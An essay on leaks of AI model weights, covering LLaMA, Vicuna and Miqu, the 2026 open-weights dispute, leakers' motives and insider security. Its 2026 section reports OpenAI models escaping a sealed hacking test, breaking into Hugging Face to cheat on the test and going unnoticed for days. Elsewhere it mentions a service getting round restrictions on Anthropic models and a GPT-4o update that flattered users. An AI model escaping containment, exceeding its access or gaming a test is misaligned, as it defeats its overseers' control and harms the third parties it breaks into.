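Stanford did not need the leak to build its chatbot Alpaca, because Meta had given it access to LLaMA, according to VentureBeat. LLaMA could continue a piece of text but had not been trained to follow instructions. To add that training, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 more with one of its models. Training the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on these took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers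 from Alpaca and OpenAI's model without knowing which had produced them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had built Alpaca, but the project showed how cheaply a university could make a useful chatbot. The leak let people without Meta's permission repeat the process.

The origin of the weights behind Vicuna, another chatbot, is less clear. Its developers were mostly at American universities, whose researchers could apply to Meta for access. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes training LLaMA for around $300 on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The developers then had GPT-4 mark several chatbots' answers to 80 questions, an evaluation they called "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna scored 638, or 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693.

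The team published Vicuna as a "delta," a file listing the difference between each Vicuna weight and the matching LLaMA weight. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.03. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that the delta is unusable alone. The team thus avoided handing out Meta's model, but anyone with the torrent could add the delta to LLaMA's weights to get Vicuna.

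| Project | How its developers got LLaMA | What the leak added |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Permission from Meta | Nothing to the original research, but outsiders could repeat it |
| llama.cpp | Unclear | Most of its early users |
| Vicuna | Unclear, though many of the team could have applied | A much larger audience able to use the published file |

If Meta would have released Llama 2 anyway, the leak mainly gave the public a capable model about four and a half months before they could legally download one. Volunteers and companies had already published large language models, such as GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM, and on 28 March the chip company Cerebras released a family it had trained from scratch, but these were weaker foundations for a chatbot.

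### The Google engineer's memo

In an internal memo, a Google engineer gave the strongest contemporary testimony that the hobbyists' work mattered. The memo itself leaked through a public chat server, and the technology newsletter SemiAnalysis published it in May 2023 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The engineer warned colleagues that open-source developers were "lapping us" and doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The engineer added that much of this work used Meta's leaked weights.

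The memo credits a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, for much of the speed. A model's weights are stored in large tables, and ordinary training may change every number in them. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two thin ones, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Multiplying the thin tables together gives a full-sized set of corrections to add to the original. The thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer, so a hobbyist can train them on one graphics card and share the result easily. But LoRA needs a good model to start from, and training one from scratch was still far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

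The memo was one employee's opinion, and both SemiAnalysis and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagreed with it. The engineer also misdated both llama.cpp and Vicuna. The memo's central prediction was that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good. Three years later, Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their revenues faster than almost any earlier technology company, though it argues that Chinese open-weight models now threaten them. The prediction may not have had a fair test, because the best free models have usually been some months behind.

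The engineer named Meta as the one clear winner, since outside developers were improving its model unpaid. LLaMA is an unusual case because Meta could use those improvements in its own products. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg explained that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access. A leak from one of those companies would probably turn out worse for the company.

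### Whether Meta would have released Llama 2 anyway

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and for nearly all commercial use. One of Miqu's defenders later claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak. Taken literally, this is very unlikely, because Zuckerberg had decided in January to speed up Meta's work on AI, and the company would have trained a successor to LLaMA with or without the leak on 4chan. The plausible version of the claim is that Meta would not have released the successor's weights without the leak.

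If that version is right, the leak deserves a great deal of credit. Goldman (2024) reported in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. A researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes open models, told her that over 90 percent of the open-source models then in use were based on Llama.

The best evidence for a causal link comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist. He told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model surprised him and other leaders. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging them to open it because it could create "an entire industry." The messages led to weekly calls about whether to open the next model, Llama 2. Zuckerberg still had not committed to doing so when he discussed Llama 2 shortly before its release, in an interview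 that The Decoder reported.

But many people at Meta wanted to publish before the leak. When LeCun was considering running Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, his first question was whether it would open-source its work. In November 2022 the laboratory released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, along with its weights. Galactica invented research papers and produced offensive answers, and Meta shut down the public demonstration after three days. LeCun later said Meta restricted LLaMA because of the anger over that episode. According to The New York Times, the Paris team that built LLaMA had wanted to release it as open source before the leak, but Meta's legal and policy staff had objected.

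Meta had other reasons to release Llama 2, since it was behind OpenAI and needed outside developers. On release day, Zuckerberg said he believed a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023), a reason he could have given without any leak. The 100,000 requests for access would also have shown the demand, although some of those people may have heard of LLaMA only because it leaked. In 2026 LeCun told the story again to Steven Levy, the journalist who had described the hacker ethic. In this version, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* relays it, LeCun and Bosworth argued vehemently for openness in the weekly debates until Zuckerberg agreed, and the leak plays no part.

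The leak probably made Meta more likely to release Llama 2 openly, by showing what developers would do with a good model and by weakening the case for restrictions that had already failed once. The size of this effect is a guess. If the leak raised the probability of an open release from 50 to 80 percent, it accounts for 30 percent of whatever good and harm Llama 2 did. The effect on Meta did not last. By the time LeCun talked with Levy, the company had become more secretive, and Chinese laboratories were publishing the best open models.

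### The harms people found

In *'RedPilled AI'* (2023), Daniel Siegel, a student of extremism at Columbia University, examined what 4chan users did with chatbots in the months after the LLaMA leak. He describes screenshots of altered LLaMA models producing antisemitic conspiracy theories. Users shared instructions for customising the models and had changed them substantially within two weeks of the leak. They also built characters that mocked a Black woman and a left-wing activist, and "smutbots" that wrote violent sexual stories.

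Siegel shows that people made such things quickly, but screenshots cannot show how many people used the bots or whether anyone became more extreme. Not all of this evidence counts against the leak, because the users made some of the characters with Character.AI, a commercial service that anyone could use. Siegel also says they got around LLaMA's built-in safety features, but LLaMA had very few because it was a raw model, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse.

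Senators Blumenthal and Hawley stressed that lack in their June 2023 letter to Zuckerberg, published by the U.S. Senate (2023). They reported that when asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. They feared fraud, malware, harassment and obscene material involving children, but the actual misuses of LLaMA they could cite were milder. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, and Stanford had taken down Alpaca's public demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford itself attributed the removal to hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The senators also conceded that without open models a few companies might dominate the field.

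Just after the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish made the boldest forecast, telling people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing." Testing it would require measuring how much spam came from language models and how much of that came from LLaMA. Software can estimate the first from the style of the messages, though with errors. The second is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what people do with a model on their own computers. A rise in machine-written phishing would be consistent with Ladish's forecast, but it wouldn't show that the leak was the cause. The spread of ChatGPT could explain it equally well, and according to the senators' letter, criminals were already using ChatGPT for phishing and malware.

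The evidence of harm is firmer for open image models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Leaks appear to account for little of this harm, since Stability AI itself published Stable Diffusion within days of the reported leak.

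### A worked example of marginal risk

The marginal risk of a leaked model is the harm people do with it available minus the harm they would have done without it. Sexual role-play is a useful example because the same trade also ran on closed models.

In 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately posted one of its own Amazon cloud keys on GitHub and recorded what happened. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that within minutes a sex-chat service was using the key to run Anthropic's models, after bypassing their restrictions. The service made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days, almost all of them sexual and some involving child abuse. This cost Permiso $3,500, or slightly under five cents a request. The people behind this trade evidently did not need a leaked model, since an exposed key gave them access to hosted ones.

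Suppose 1,000 people want a chatbot for role-play that the big companies forbid. Without a leaked model, 700 of them would get such a chatbot anyway, by tricking commercial models or paying someone who has hijacked an account. A leaked model raises that number to 900. The leak therefore adds 200 users, even if 600 of the 900 use the leaked model because it is more convenient. Counting all 600 people who misuse the leaked model would make the leak look three times as harmful as it was.

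A leak that adds little risk at first may add more later, as companies close other routes. If the companies improve their defences so that only 300 people could manage without the leaked model, while 900 still manage with it, the marginal effect triples to 600, although the leaked file is the same. These numbers are invented, but companies do tighten their controls. After Permiso's experiment, Amazon added its AI service to the list of things it restricts when a customer's key leaks. It could not have restricted a model on someone's own computer in this way.

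LLaMA probably increased this trade somewhat. Fortune interviewed 18 developers and founders for an earlier article, which Krebs quotes, and concluded that OpenAI had started the market for uncensored chatbots and that Meta's Llama had accelerated it. But the article refers to Meta's release, which may mean Llama 2 rather than the leaked model. Benefits that people could have had without the leak should be discounted too, so the leak deserves little credit for helping a student who could have used ChatGPT for free.

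### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the dispute was about models far more capable than LLaMA. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their safeguards turned off. The models escaped from the sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that they used a previously unknown exploit, and that OpenAI's staff did not know for several days.

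None of the models that carried out the attack was open-weight, but both sides found support in it. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands and the models could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The model helped staff go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

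Others worried about how soon anyone could download a model capable of the same attack. Uren cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. People can also remove an open model's safeguards quickly. Perrigo reported that AI safety advocates saw the incident as a sign of worse ones to come once open models caught up.

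Meanwhile, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, which one independent ranking placed third in the world. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the model as close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output, and threatened sanctions. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, organised an open letter against restrictions. Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and many other companies signed it, followed later by OpenAI and Google.

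The best argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter on Microsoft's site, is about security. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release, but they argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need comparable models that they can inspect and adapt. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them means one failure could affect everyone. Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders, and the leaks themselves support the point about breaches.

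Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not sign the letter. In a reply on the Anthropic website three days later, he denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good," since they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. He argued that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. The letter assumes that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where someone might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

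Cybersecurity and biology may differ here. A defender who finds a software flaw with a model can often fix it the same week and send the fix to everyone at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 is therefore good evidence about defence in cybersecurity but very little about biology. Amodei's fear about biology is also a forecast, which he presents as a question to test.

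Critics thought Anthropic had a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported a complaint from David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by keeping competitors out. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. LeCun accused such companies of lobbying to make open source illegal, and compared them to the authorities who resisted the printing press. He argued that language models spread knowledge and do not create it. That was a fair description of LLaMA, but it fits less well with models that break into a company through a flaw nobody had used before. The critics are right that Anthropic would gain from rules that burden its open competitors, but Nvidia also gains when more organisations run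 their own models on its chips.

The human rights campaigner Alex Gladstein made a sympathetic case for open weights that November in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy. He imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company that a government can force to hand over records or that a spy can infiltrate. A model running on her own laptop doesn't send her questions to anyone. Commercial services also usually require a credit card from a reputable bank, which excludes billions of people. In two years of helping activists use AI, Gladstein has seen them build tools for organising protests more safely and supporting prisoners' families.

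Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough for the work he has in mind, and a laptop offers no protection against police who seize it or infect it with spyware. Repressive governments can download open models too. Goldman notes a Reuters report that China's army had built military tools on an early version of Llama. But Gladstein's case is still very strong on marginal benefit, because a lone dissident may have no alternative to an open model, while a government with its own laboratories usually has one.

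None of it requires a leak. The dissident can download a model whose developer chose to publish it, as Hugging Face did. The companies that signed the letter defended a developer's freedom to release its own weights and wanted the law to deal with people who unlawfully extract value from closed models.

### Why LLaMA is a poor guide to a frontier leak

LLaMA's release did no known catastrophic harm, and a defender of leaking could cite it as Presser cited GPT-2, but the precedent is always a weaker model than the one in question. LLaMA could write a fraudulent letter, so its leak provides some evidence about that risk, but none about what happens when anyone can download a model that can gain access to Hugging Face's systems, which LLaMA could not have done.

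The alternatives to a leaked model have also changed. In March 2023 anyone could use ChatGPT, which was better than LLaMA at most things, so the leak gave criminals privacy but little new ability. In 2026 the models that companies hold back often have abilities the public cannot get elsewhere. A leaked copy of Mythos, for instance, would have given attackers a new way to find security flaws.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been giving security firms early access to their strongest models so they can repair widely used software first. Uren reports that Linux developers disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July, and suspects that AI found many of them. A model that leaked during this work would reach attackers before the repairs were finished, whereas the same model released a year later might do much less damage.

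A developer can also withdraw a closed model when something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that year. A leaked model cannot be withdrawn either, and it might leak before the developer has finished testing it, or be an internal version without safeguards, like the models that attacked Hugging Face.

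At the same time, a leak could now do less good. In early 2023, a hobbyist who wanted to run a model of LLaMA's quality at home had no legal substitute. If open models are four to seven months behind, a leak of a frontier model gives the public a model of that quality only about half a year sooner. For most purposes, including nearly everything people did with LLaMA, a model from half a year ago is good enough. A frontier model is also likely to need far more hardware than a laptop, so fewer of the people Presser had in mind could run it, while organised criminals and governments could afford the machines.

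Half a year matters most where being first is an advantage, such as in finding flaws before anyone has fixed them. Some of those who would gain are defenders, and Hugging Face might have welcomed a stronger model in July, but a leaker cannot give the file to defenders alone.

This comparison depends on legal open models continuing to improve. Uren suspects that their golden age is ending, because the US government has threatened the Chinese companies that publish many of the best ones and the Chinese government is reportedly considering limits on exporting them. If both governments followed through, the public would have fewer good legal models to use, so a leaked model would be much more useful to them, and also more useful to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

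## How strongly the ideology moved the leakers

Swartz signed a manifesto two years before he copied JSTOR's articles, while llamanon and Miqu Dev gave no known reason for their leaks. Because their records differ so much, it helps to ask the same questions about each person. Did they voice the belief before they acted? Does the belief explain why they chose that target, and why they gave the material to everyone instead of selling it? What did they stand to lose? Would grievance, status, curiosity or convenience explain the act just as well?

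The cases then fall on a scale with four steps:

1. Absent from the record: neither the person nor anyone else offered the belief as a reason for the act.
2. Supplied by others: admirers or commentators offered it, but the person did not.
3. Stated among other reasons: the person voiced it, along with motives that had little to do with it.
4. Stated beforehand and matched by conduct: the person voiced it first and then did roughly what it recommends.

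The scale grades the evidence that ideology motivated a leak, not how strongly the leaker believed in the ideology. A committed believer who leaked a model anonymously and never explained why would get a low grade.

Evidence supports ideology as a motive only if it would be less likely without the ideology. Suppose, using invented figures, that believers in free information always publish what they take, people after status publish nine times in ten, and people after money publish one time in 20. Publication would then favour ideology over money by 20 to 1, but over status by only 10 to 9. This is why the fact that a leaker took no money rules out greed but little else. Taking risks is also weak evidence of ideology, since people take risks out of anger too. Beliefs stated before the leak are better evidence, because someone who has not yet done anything has less need of an excuse, although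 Sykes and Matza pointed out that offenders can prepare their excuses in advance.

| Who | Grade | Reasoning | What else could explain the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers of DeCSS | Supplied by others | One hoped for a Linux player, but Johansen tried to keep the source code secret. Supporters talked of intellectual freedom | Technical challenge, rivalry, wanting to copy films |
| Swartz | Stated beforehand and matched by conduct | He signed the manifesto, then copied the kind of archive it describes, though he published none of it | A research project, a habit of collecting data |
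| llamanon | Supplied by others | The guide signed with that name is technical, and other people made the case for openness | Wanting private, unfiltered chatbots |
| Presser | Stated among other reasons | He wanted individual hackers to have professional tools, and said so under his own name | Technical challenge, an audience, his own use |
| Miqu's leaker | Supplied by others | The model's page gives settings and no reasons, and strangers wrote the defence | Enthusiasm for the model, showing off |
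| The Sora group | Stated among other reasons | The letter offers everyone access and praises open-source tools, after longer complaints | Unpaid work, OpenAI's use of artists for publicity |

Swartz is the only one of the six with the highest rating, although he never released the JSTOR articles. The court records he copied and gave away soon after signing the manifesto support the rating more clearly, but that release was lawful. Under a stricter standard that counted only publication as conduct matching the ideology, the JSTOR case would rate lower, and no one would have the highest rating for an unlawful release.

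The DeCSS grade is the most debatable. The nomad wrote about a Linux player before anyone had threatened to sue, and sharing code with other programmers for that purpose is ordinary open-source cooperation. But a person can want to play DVDs on Linux without believing that everything useful should be free to copy. Someone who considers that cooperation close enough to the belief would put the nomad on the third step, though the case for moving Johansen is weaker.

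Presser had acted on a belief in openness before, with Books3, so he did not invent it to excuse the mirror. But he also had personal uses in mind. In the interview he published as shawwn, he looked forward to a model that would read his email, book his doctor's appointments and deal with AT&T's billing department. He recalled that the volunteers who helped start EleutherAI had worked as hard as they could "just because it was such a cool project." He was also copying something already public, which took less courage than the original leak.

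The low grades for llamanon and Miqu Dev may partly reflect the leakers' caution about being identified. But a statement in favor of free information would have done little to identify them, so its absence is slight evidence against a strong ideological motive.

### Two people who leaked to WikiLeaks

Chelsea Manning and Joshua Schulte both gave American government secrets to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, but the evidence about their motives is very different.

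Manning was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who sent the site 260,000 diplomatic cables, logs of the Iraq war and a video of a helicopter attack in Baghdad. In May 2010 she described this in online chats with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who reported her. Wired's *'I Can't Believe What I'm Confessing to You'* (2010) printed about a quarter of the chat logs. Manning said she could have sold the material to Russia or China, and Lamo asked why she hadn't. She replied that it belonged in the public domain, that "information should be free," and that another state would only use it to get an edge. She wrote that in the open it "should be a public good," then corrected "be a" to "do the." The correction shows that she meant the release would benefit people, not that the material was a public good in the economist's sense.

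Few leakers have explained so directly why they chose to publish rather than sell. Manning had not yet been charged, and she seems to have trusted Lamo. But she gave this explanation after sending the files, so on this evidence she belongs on the third step.

She also had other reasons. She hoped for "worldwide discussion, debates, and reforms." She traced her disillusionment to an order to investigate 15 people whom the Iraqi police had detained over printed literature. The literature turned out to be a critique of corruption in the prime minister's cabinet, but when she ran to tell an officer, he told her to shut up and help find more detainees. She was also isolated, awaiting discharge, and tired of colleagues who ignored her unless they needed something. She evidently knew what she was risking. In a fuller transcript that an anonymous source gave to the blog Boing Boing (*Wikileaks*,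 2010), she writes that she would not mind life in prison or execution so much if it weren't for the thought of her picture in the world's press.

Manning thought the documents exposed wrongdoing, and a person can want to expose wrongdoing without believing that information in general should be free. People who leak model weights seldom have that reason, because a file of numbers does not document misconduct. However, Manning also told Lamo that no human could read all of the cables. She can't have judged each one worth exposing, so a more general belief in openness probably partly motivated her.

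Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, the agency moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a fellow developer. In April he restored his own control over a project he had left, and managers took away his administrator privileges in response. On 20 April he used a session he had secretly kept open to copy the whole archive of tools, which he then sent to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks began publishing the material the following March.

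The judge who sentenced Schulte in 2024 found that he was "not driven by any sense of altruism" but by "anger, spite and perceived grievance" (Neumeister, 2024, *Ex-CIA programmer gets 40 years for passing spy secrets to WikiLeaks*). Most of the 40-year sentence was for the CIA theft, and the rest was for possessing child sexual abuse images. The court inferred the motive, because Schulte told the FBI that he had not taken the files and so gave no reason for taking them. But the timing supports the judge's finding, since the theft came within days of Schulte losing his privileges.

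Two years later, in jail, Schulte planned what he called an "information war." He intended to publish a manifesto, and wrote in a journal that he would close embassies and end American occupation across the world. The record of the theft itself shows no belief in free information, though someone who read only his jail writings might take him for a political leaker. That is a good reason to give more weight to statements made before an act than to those made afterwards.

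### A release that did not happen

In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student, decided to rebuild the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was withholding for fear of misuse. Google lent him the main computing power free of charge, and he spent about 200 hours and several hundred euros on the project. In June he announced that he would publish the result on 1 July. He called himself a curious hacker and wrote a long essay defending the plan, arguing among other things that the model might push people to take online misinformation more seriously.

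Releasing the copy would not have been a leak, since Leahy had trained it himself and needed nobody's consent to share it. But he meant to overrule OpenAI's decision about what the public could safely have, as a leaker does. He had also stated his reasons beforehand and spent weeks acting on them.

Leahy asked people to talk him out of it. In his follow-up post, *Addendum*, he repeated that he was "100% open to the idea that I am wrong" and admitted that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. Three people from OpenAI spent an hour with him and did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, then persuaded him with an argument about precedent. Someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's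 safety concerns. Six days after the first essay, Leahy announced that he would keep the model private, although he still held most of his original views about GPT-2.

Some people who followed the affair suspected that status had more to do with Leahy's decision not to release his copy. It was weaker than a much smaller model OpenAI had already published, so releasing it would have impressed nobody, and well-known researchers had treated him with respect. Leahy wrote that he had half expected everyone to ignore him. But when he discovered that the copy was weak, he at first became more willing to release it, because it could do little harm, and the meeting with OpenAI should have been enough if all he wanted was attention. The argument about precedent better explains the timing of his decision.

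His restraint did not keep similar models out of public hands, because two master's students released their own copy later that year. *OpenGPT-2* defends the release by arguing that a great many people could have done the same, and that researchers need such models to counter machine-written text. That is mainly an argument about marginal risk, and someone with no interest in hacker principles could make it. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that training a model of that class by then cost about $20.

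Leahy's case is good evidence that a belief in openness can bring someone to the point of releasing a model, and that the same person can decide against the release while still holding that belief. His decision also depended on his freedom to announce the plan. Someone with access to another party's weights can't announce a release date and invite objections without losing that access and probably their job, so nobody gets the chance to argue with them.

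### What moves open-source programmers

There are no surveys of people who leak models, but researchers have often asked open-source programmers why they give their work away. Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, questioned 684 developers on 287 projects and let each choose up to three reasons for contributing:

| Reason | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9% |
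| To improve programming skills | 41.3% |
| Needing the software for work | 33.8% |
| Believing that source code should be open | 33.1% |
| Needing the software outside work | 29.7% |
| Obligation, because they use such software | 28.6% |
| Disliking proprietary software and wanting to defeat it | 11.3% |
| Reputation in the community | 11.0% |

Belief in open code matters to many of these people, but two-thirds did not put it among their three main reasons for working on a project, although 83 percent agreed that the hacker community was a primary source of their identity. Identifying as a hacker is therefore a poor guide to whether openness motivates someone's work. The best predictor of the hours people put in was how creative they felt on the project, which had nearly twice the effect of being paid. Belief in open code was not a significant predictor.

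Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, asked 242 open-source contributors why they contributed. Answering in their own words, 12.9 percent gave an ideological reason for starting and 8.8 percent gave one for continuing. When the researchers then showed everyone a list of possible reasons, 80 percent agreed that they contributed because they believed source code should be open.

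Open answers probably undercount the belief, since people may not mention something they take for granted. But the gap is still a reason for caution about interviews with leakers, because people can agree with a reason without having acted on it. Presser, for example, may have believed in the benefits he described, but he told The Verge how he had built his mirror and gave his estimate of the benefits only when the reporter asked about them.

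People may sincerely hold a motive and still do little about it. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, pooled 29 samples covering 9,632 contributors, some from related fields such as citizen science. Each of the eight factors they studied was at least as closely related to people's intention to keep contributing as to the work they did. They left out ideology because few studies report it and those few define it differently, so more than two decades of research have not produced a pooled figure for the motive that matters most here. These findings concern legal work that people can be proud of, and there is little reason to expect stated beliefs to predict an illegal act any better.

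### How little the belief predicts

A belief that most people in a group share is little help in identifying the few who will leak. Believers stand out most when every leaker is a believer. In that case, a believer's chance of leaking is the group's average chance divided by the share of the group who hold the belief. So if 80 percent hold it, a believer is at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as likely to leak as the average member.

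Meta gave LLaMA to about 4,000 outside researchers, and one leak followed. Taking 1 in 4,000 as the overall rate, and borrowing the shares of believers from the two surveys, gives these upper limits:

| Measure of belief | Share who hold it | Highest possible chance that a believer leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Agree when asked | 80% | 1 in 3,200 |
| Name it among three main reasons | 33.1% | 1 in 1,324 |
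| Mention ideology unprompted as a reason for starting | 12.9% | 1 in 516 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that llamanon was a believer and that AI researchers resemble open-source programmers. Nobody knows whether llamanon was a believer. Some of the 4,000 may also have received LLaMA after the leak. If only 400 had it by then, every chance in the table would be ten times higher, and the highest would still be about 2 percent.

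The figure is higher for the Sora programme. About 300 artists had access, and 17 artists and groups signed the letter by name, or roughly 1 in 18. The true share of testers could be lower, because some signatories may not have been testers, or higher, because the letter also mentions anonymous testers. Signing a letter was much easier than leaking. If one person supplied the credentials, the rate for the leak itself was about 1 in 300.

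If the artists favoured openness as widely as the programmers in Gerosa's survey, 240 of the 300 held the belief, and at least 223 of those did not sign the protest. If only a third held it, as in the older survey, about 99 did, and at least 82 of those did not sign. Either way, the great majority of believers did not publicly join the protest, even though joining mostly meant giving up a free tool.

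Belief in free information may still have made the difference for leakers who already had access and another reason to act, such as a grievance or an admiring audience. The calculation rules out only the simpler theory that the belief is enough on its own to make people leak models, since almost no one who holds that belief has leaked anything.

### Outsiders, employees and thieves

The LLaMA, Miqu and Sora leaks all appear to have come from outsiders to whom a developer had given early access. Noor Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, thought LLaMA's leaker was most likely someone with early access, and Presser agreed. Mistral blamed a customer's employee, and the signatories of the Sora letter described themselves as testers. No developer's own employee is known to have leaked its weights out of a belief in free information. LLaMA cannot be completely ruled out as such a case, because nobody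 has publicly identified llamanon. A company that caught an employee before a leak might also well keep it quiet.

Employees have more to lose than testers, including salaries, shares and the prospect of another job in a small industry. Those who favour openness can also argue for it at work, as LeCun did at Meta before the release of Llama 2. An outside tester has less influence over the company and less reason to be loyal to it. So the pattern may reflect people's positions more than their beliefs.

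Insiders do steal from AI companies for more ordinary reasons. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took hundreds of confidential documents about the company's AI chip technology to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 1 September a judge sentenced him to one day short of a year in prison for stealing trade secrets and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

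Ding took documents, not weights, but the case shows why thefts for profit rarely become leaks. The files were valuable to a startup only as long as its competitors didn't have them, so publishing them would have destroyed that value. The groups that broke into Mistral and Mercor also wanted money. Thieves who sell or use what they take have reason to hide the theft, so it is less likely to become known than a public leak. The known cases therefore probably make ideology look more common among people who take AI companies' secrets than it is.

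### Guarding against an ideological leaker

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a report on preventing the theft of model weights, which it calls the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct attack methods. It ranks attackers by capacity, from opportunistic criminals after money to well-funded states. RAND (2026) extends the framework beyond weights.

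An ideological insider's capacity is a poor measure of the danger they pose. Whoever leaked LLaMA needed only a working download link, and the Sora group needed only credentials that OpenAI had issued. A hacktivist who has to break in from outside faces the same defences as a criminal with the same skills. RAND's more basic advice is more relevant to the leaks so far. In its newsletter, RAND urges companies to authorise fewer people to access the weights and to set up programmes for detecting insider threats.

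In October 2023, OpenAI announced that it was investing in safeguards against insiders and that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, VentureBeat reported. Other outsiders used the models through an API, so they could leak access, as the Sora testers later did, but not the weights.

These measures work even if nobody knows why a person might leak. Screening people for the belief would be hopeless. If 80 percent of 4,000 people with access favour openness, a test for that opinion would flag 3,200 people in order to find one leaker. It would also drive away people the company needs. Reducing access is far more effective. If each person independently has a 1 in 4,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent with 4,000 people and about 10 percent with 400. But reducing access also means fewer researchers can study the model, and Meta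 shared LLaMA so that researchers could study it.

There is little evidence that companies can weaken the motive by being more open. Meta and Mistral were among the more open developers, and both had model weights leaked, largely because they had given copies to outsiders. There have apparently been no weights leaks since 2025, but that may be due as much to better security as to the supply of open models. Gerosa and colleagues found that opposition to large software companies and proprietary software was a less popular reason for contributing to open source than most others, and suggested that this might be because companies had come to support open source. But Lakhani and Wolf's survey found that wanting to defeat proprietary software was already an unpopular reason in 2001 and 2002, before most of that shift.

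Fairer terms for testers might do more to prevent leaks, at least when the complaint is about terms. Elwes called OpenAI's programme "rife with legal and creative limitations," but a tester who wrote in Domus and also favoured open models found its terms fair and did not join the protest. This is only one tester's account, and no company is known to have tested whether better terms prevent leaks.

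Paying people does not seem to change what they think about openness. Among the developers Lakhani and Wolf surveyed, 30.6 percent of those paid for their contributions said a main reason they contributed was their belief that code should be open, compared with 34.8 percent of volunteers. The difference was not statistically significant. If artists are similar, paying the Sora testers properly would have done little to change their views on open-source tools. It would, however, have removed the complaint that took up the most space in their letter.
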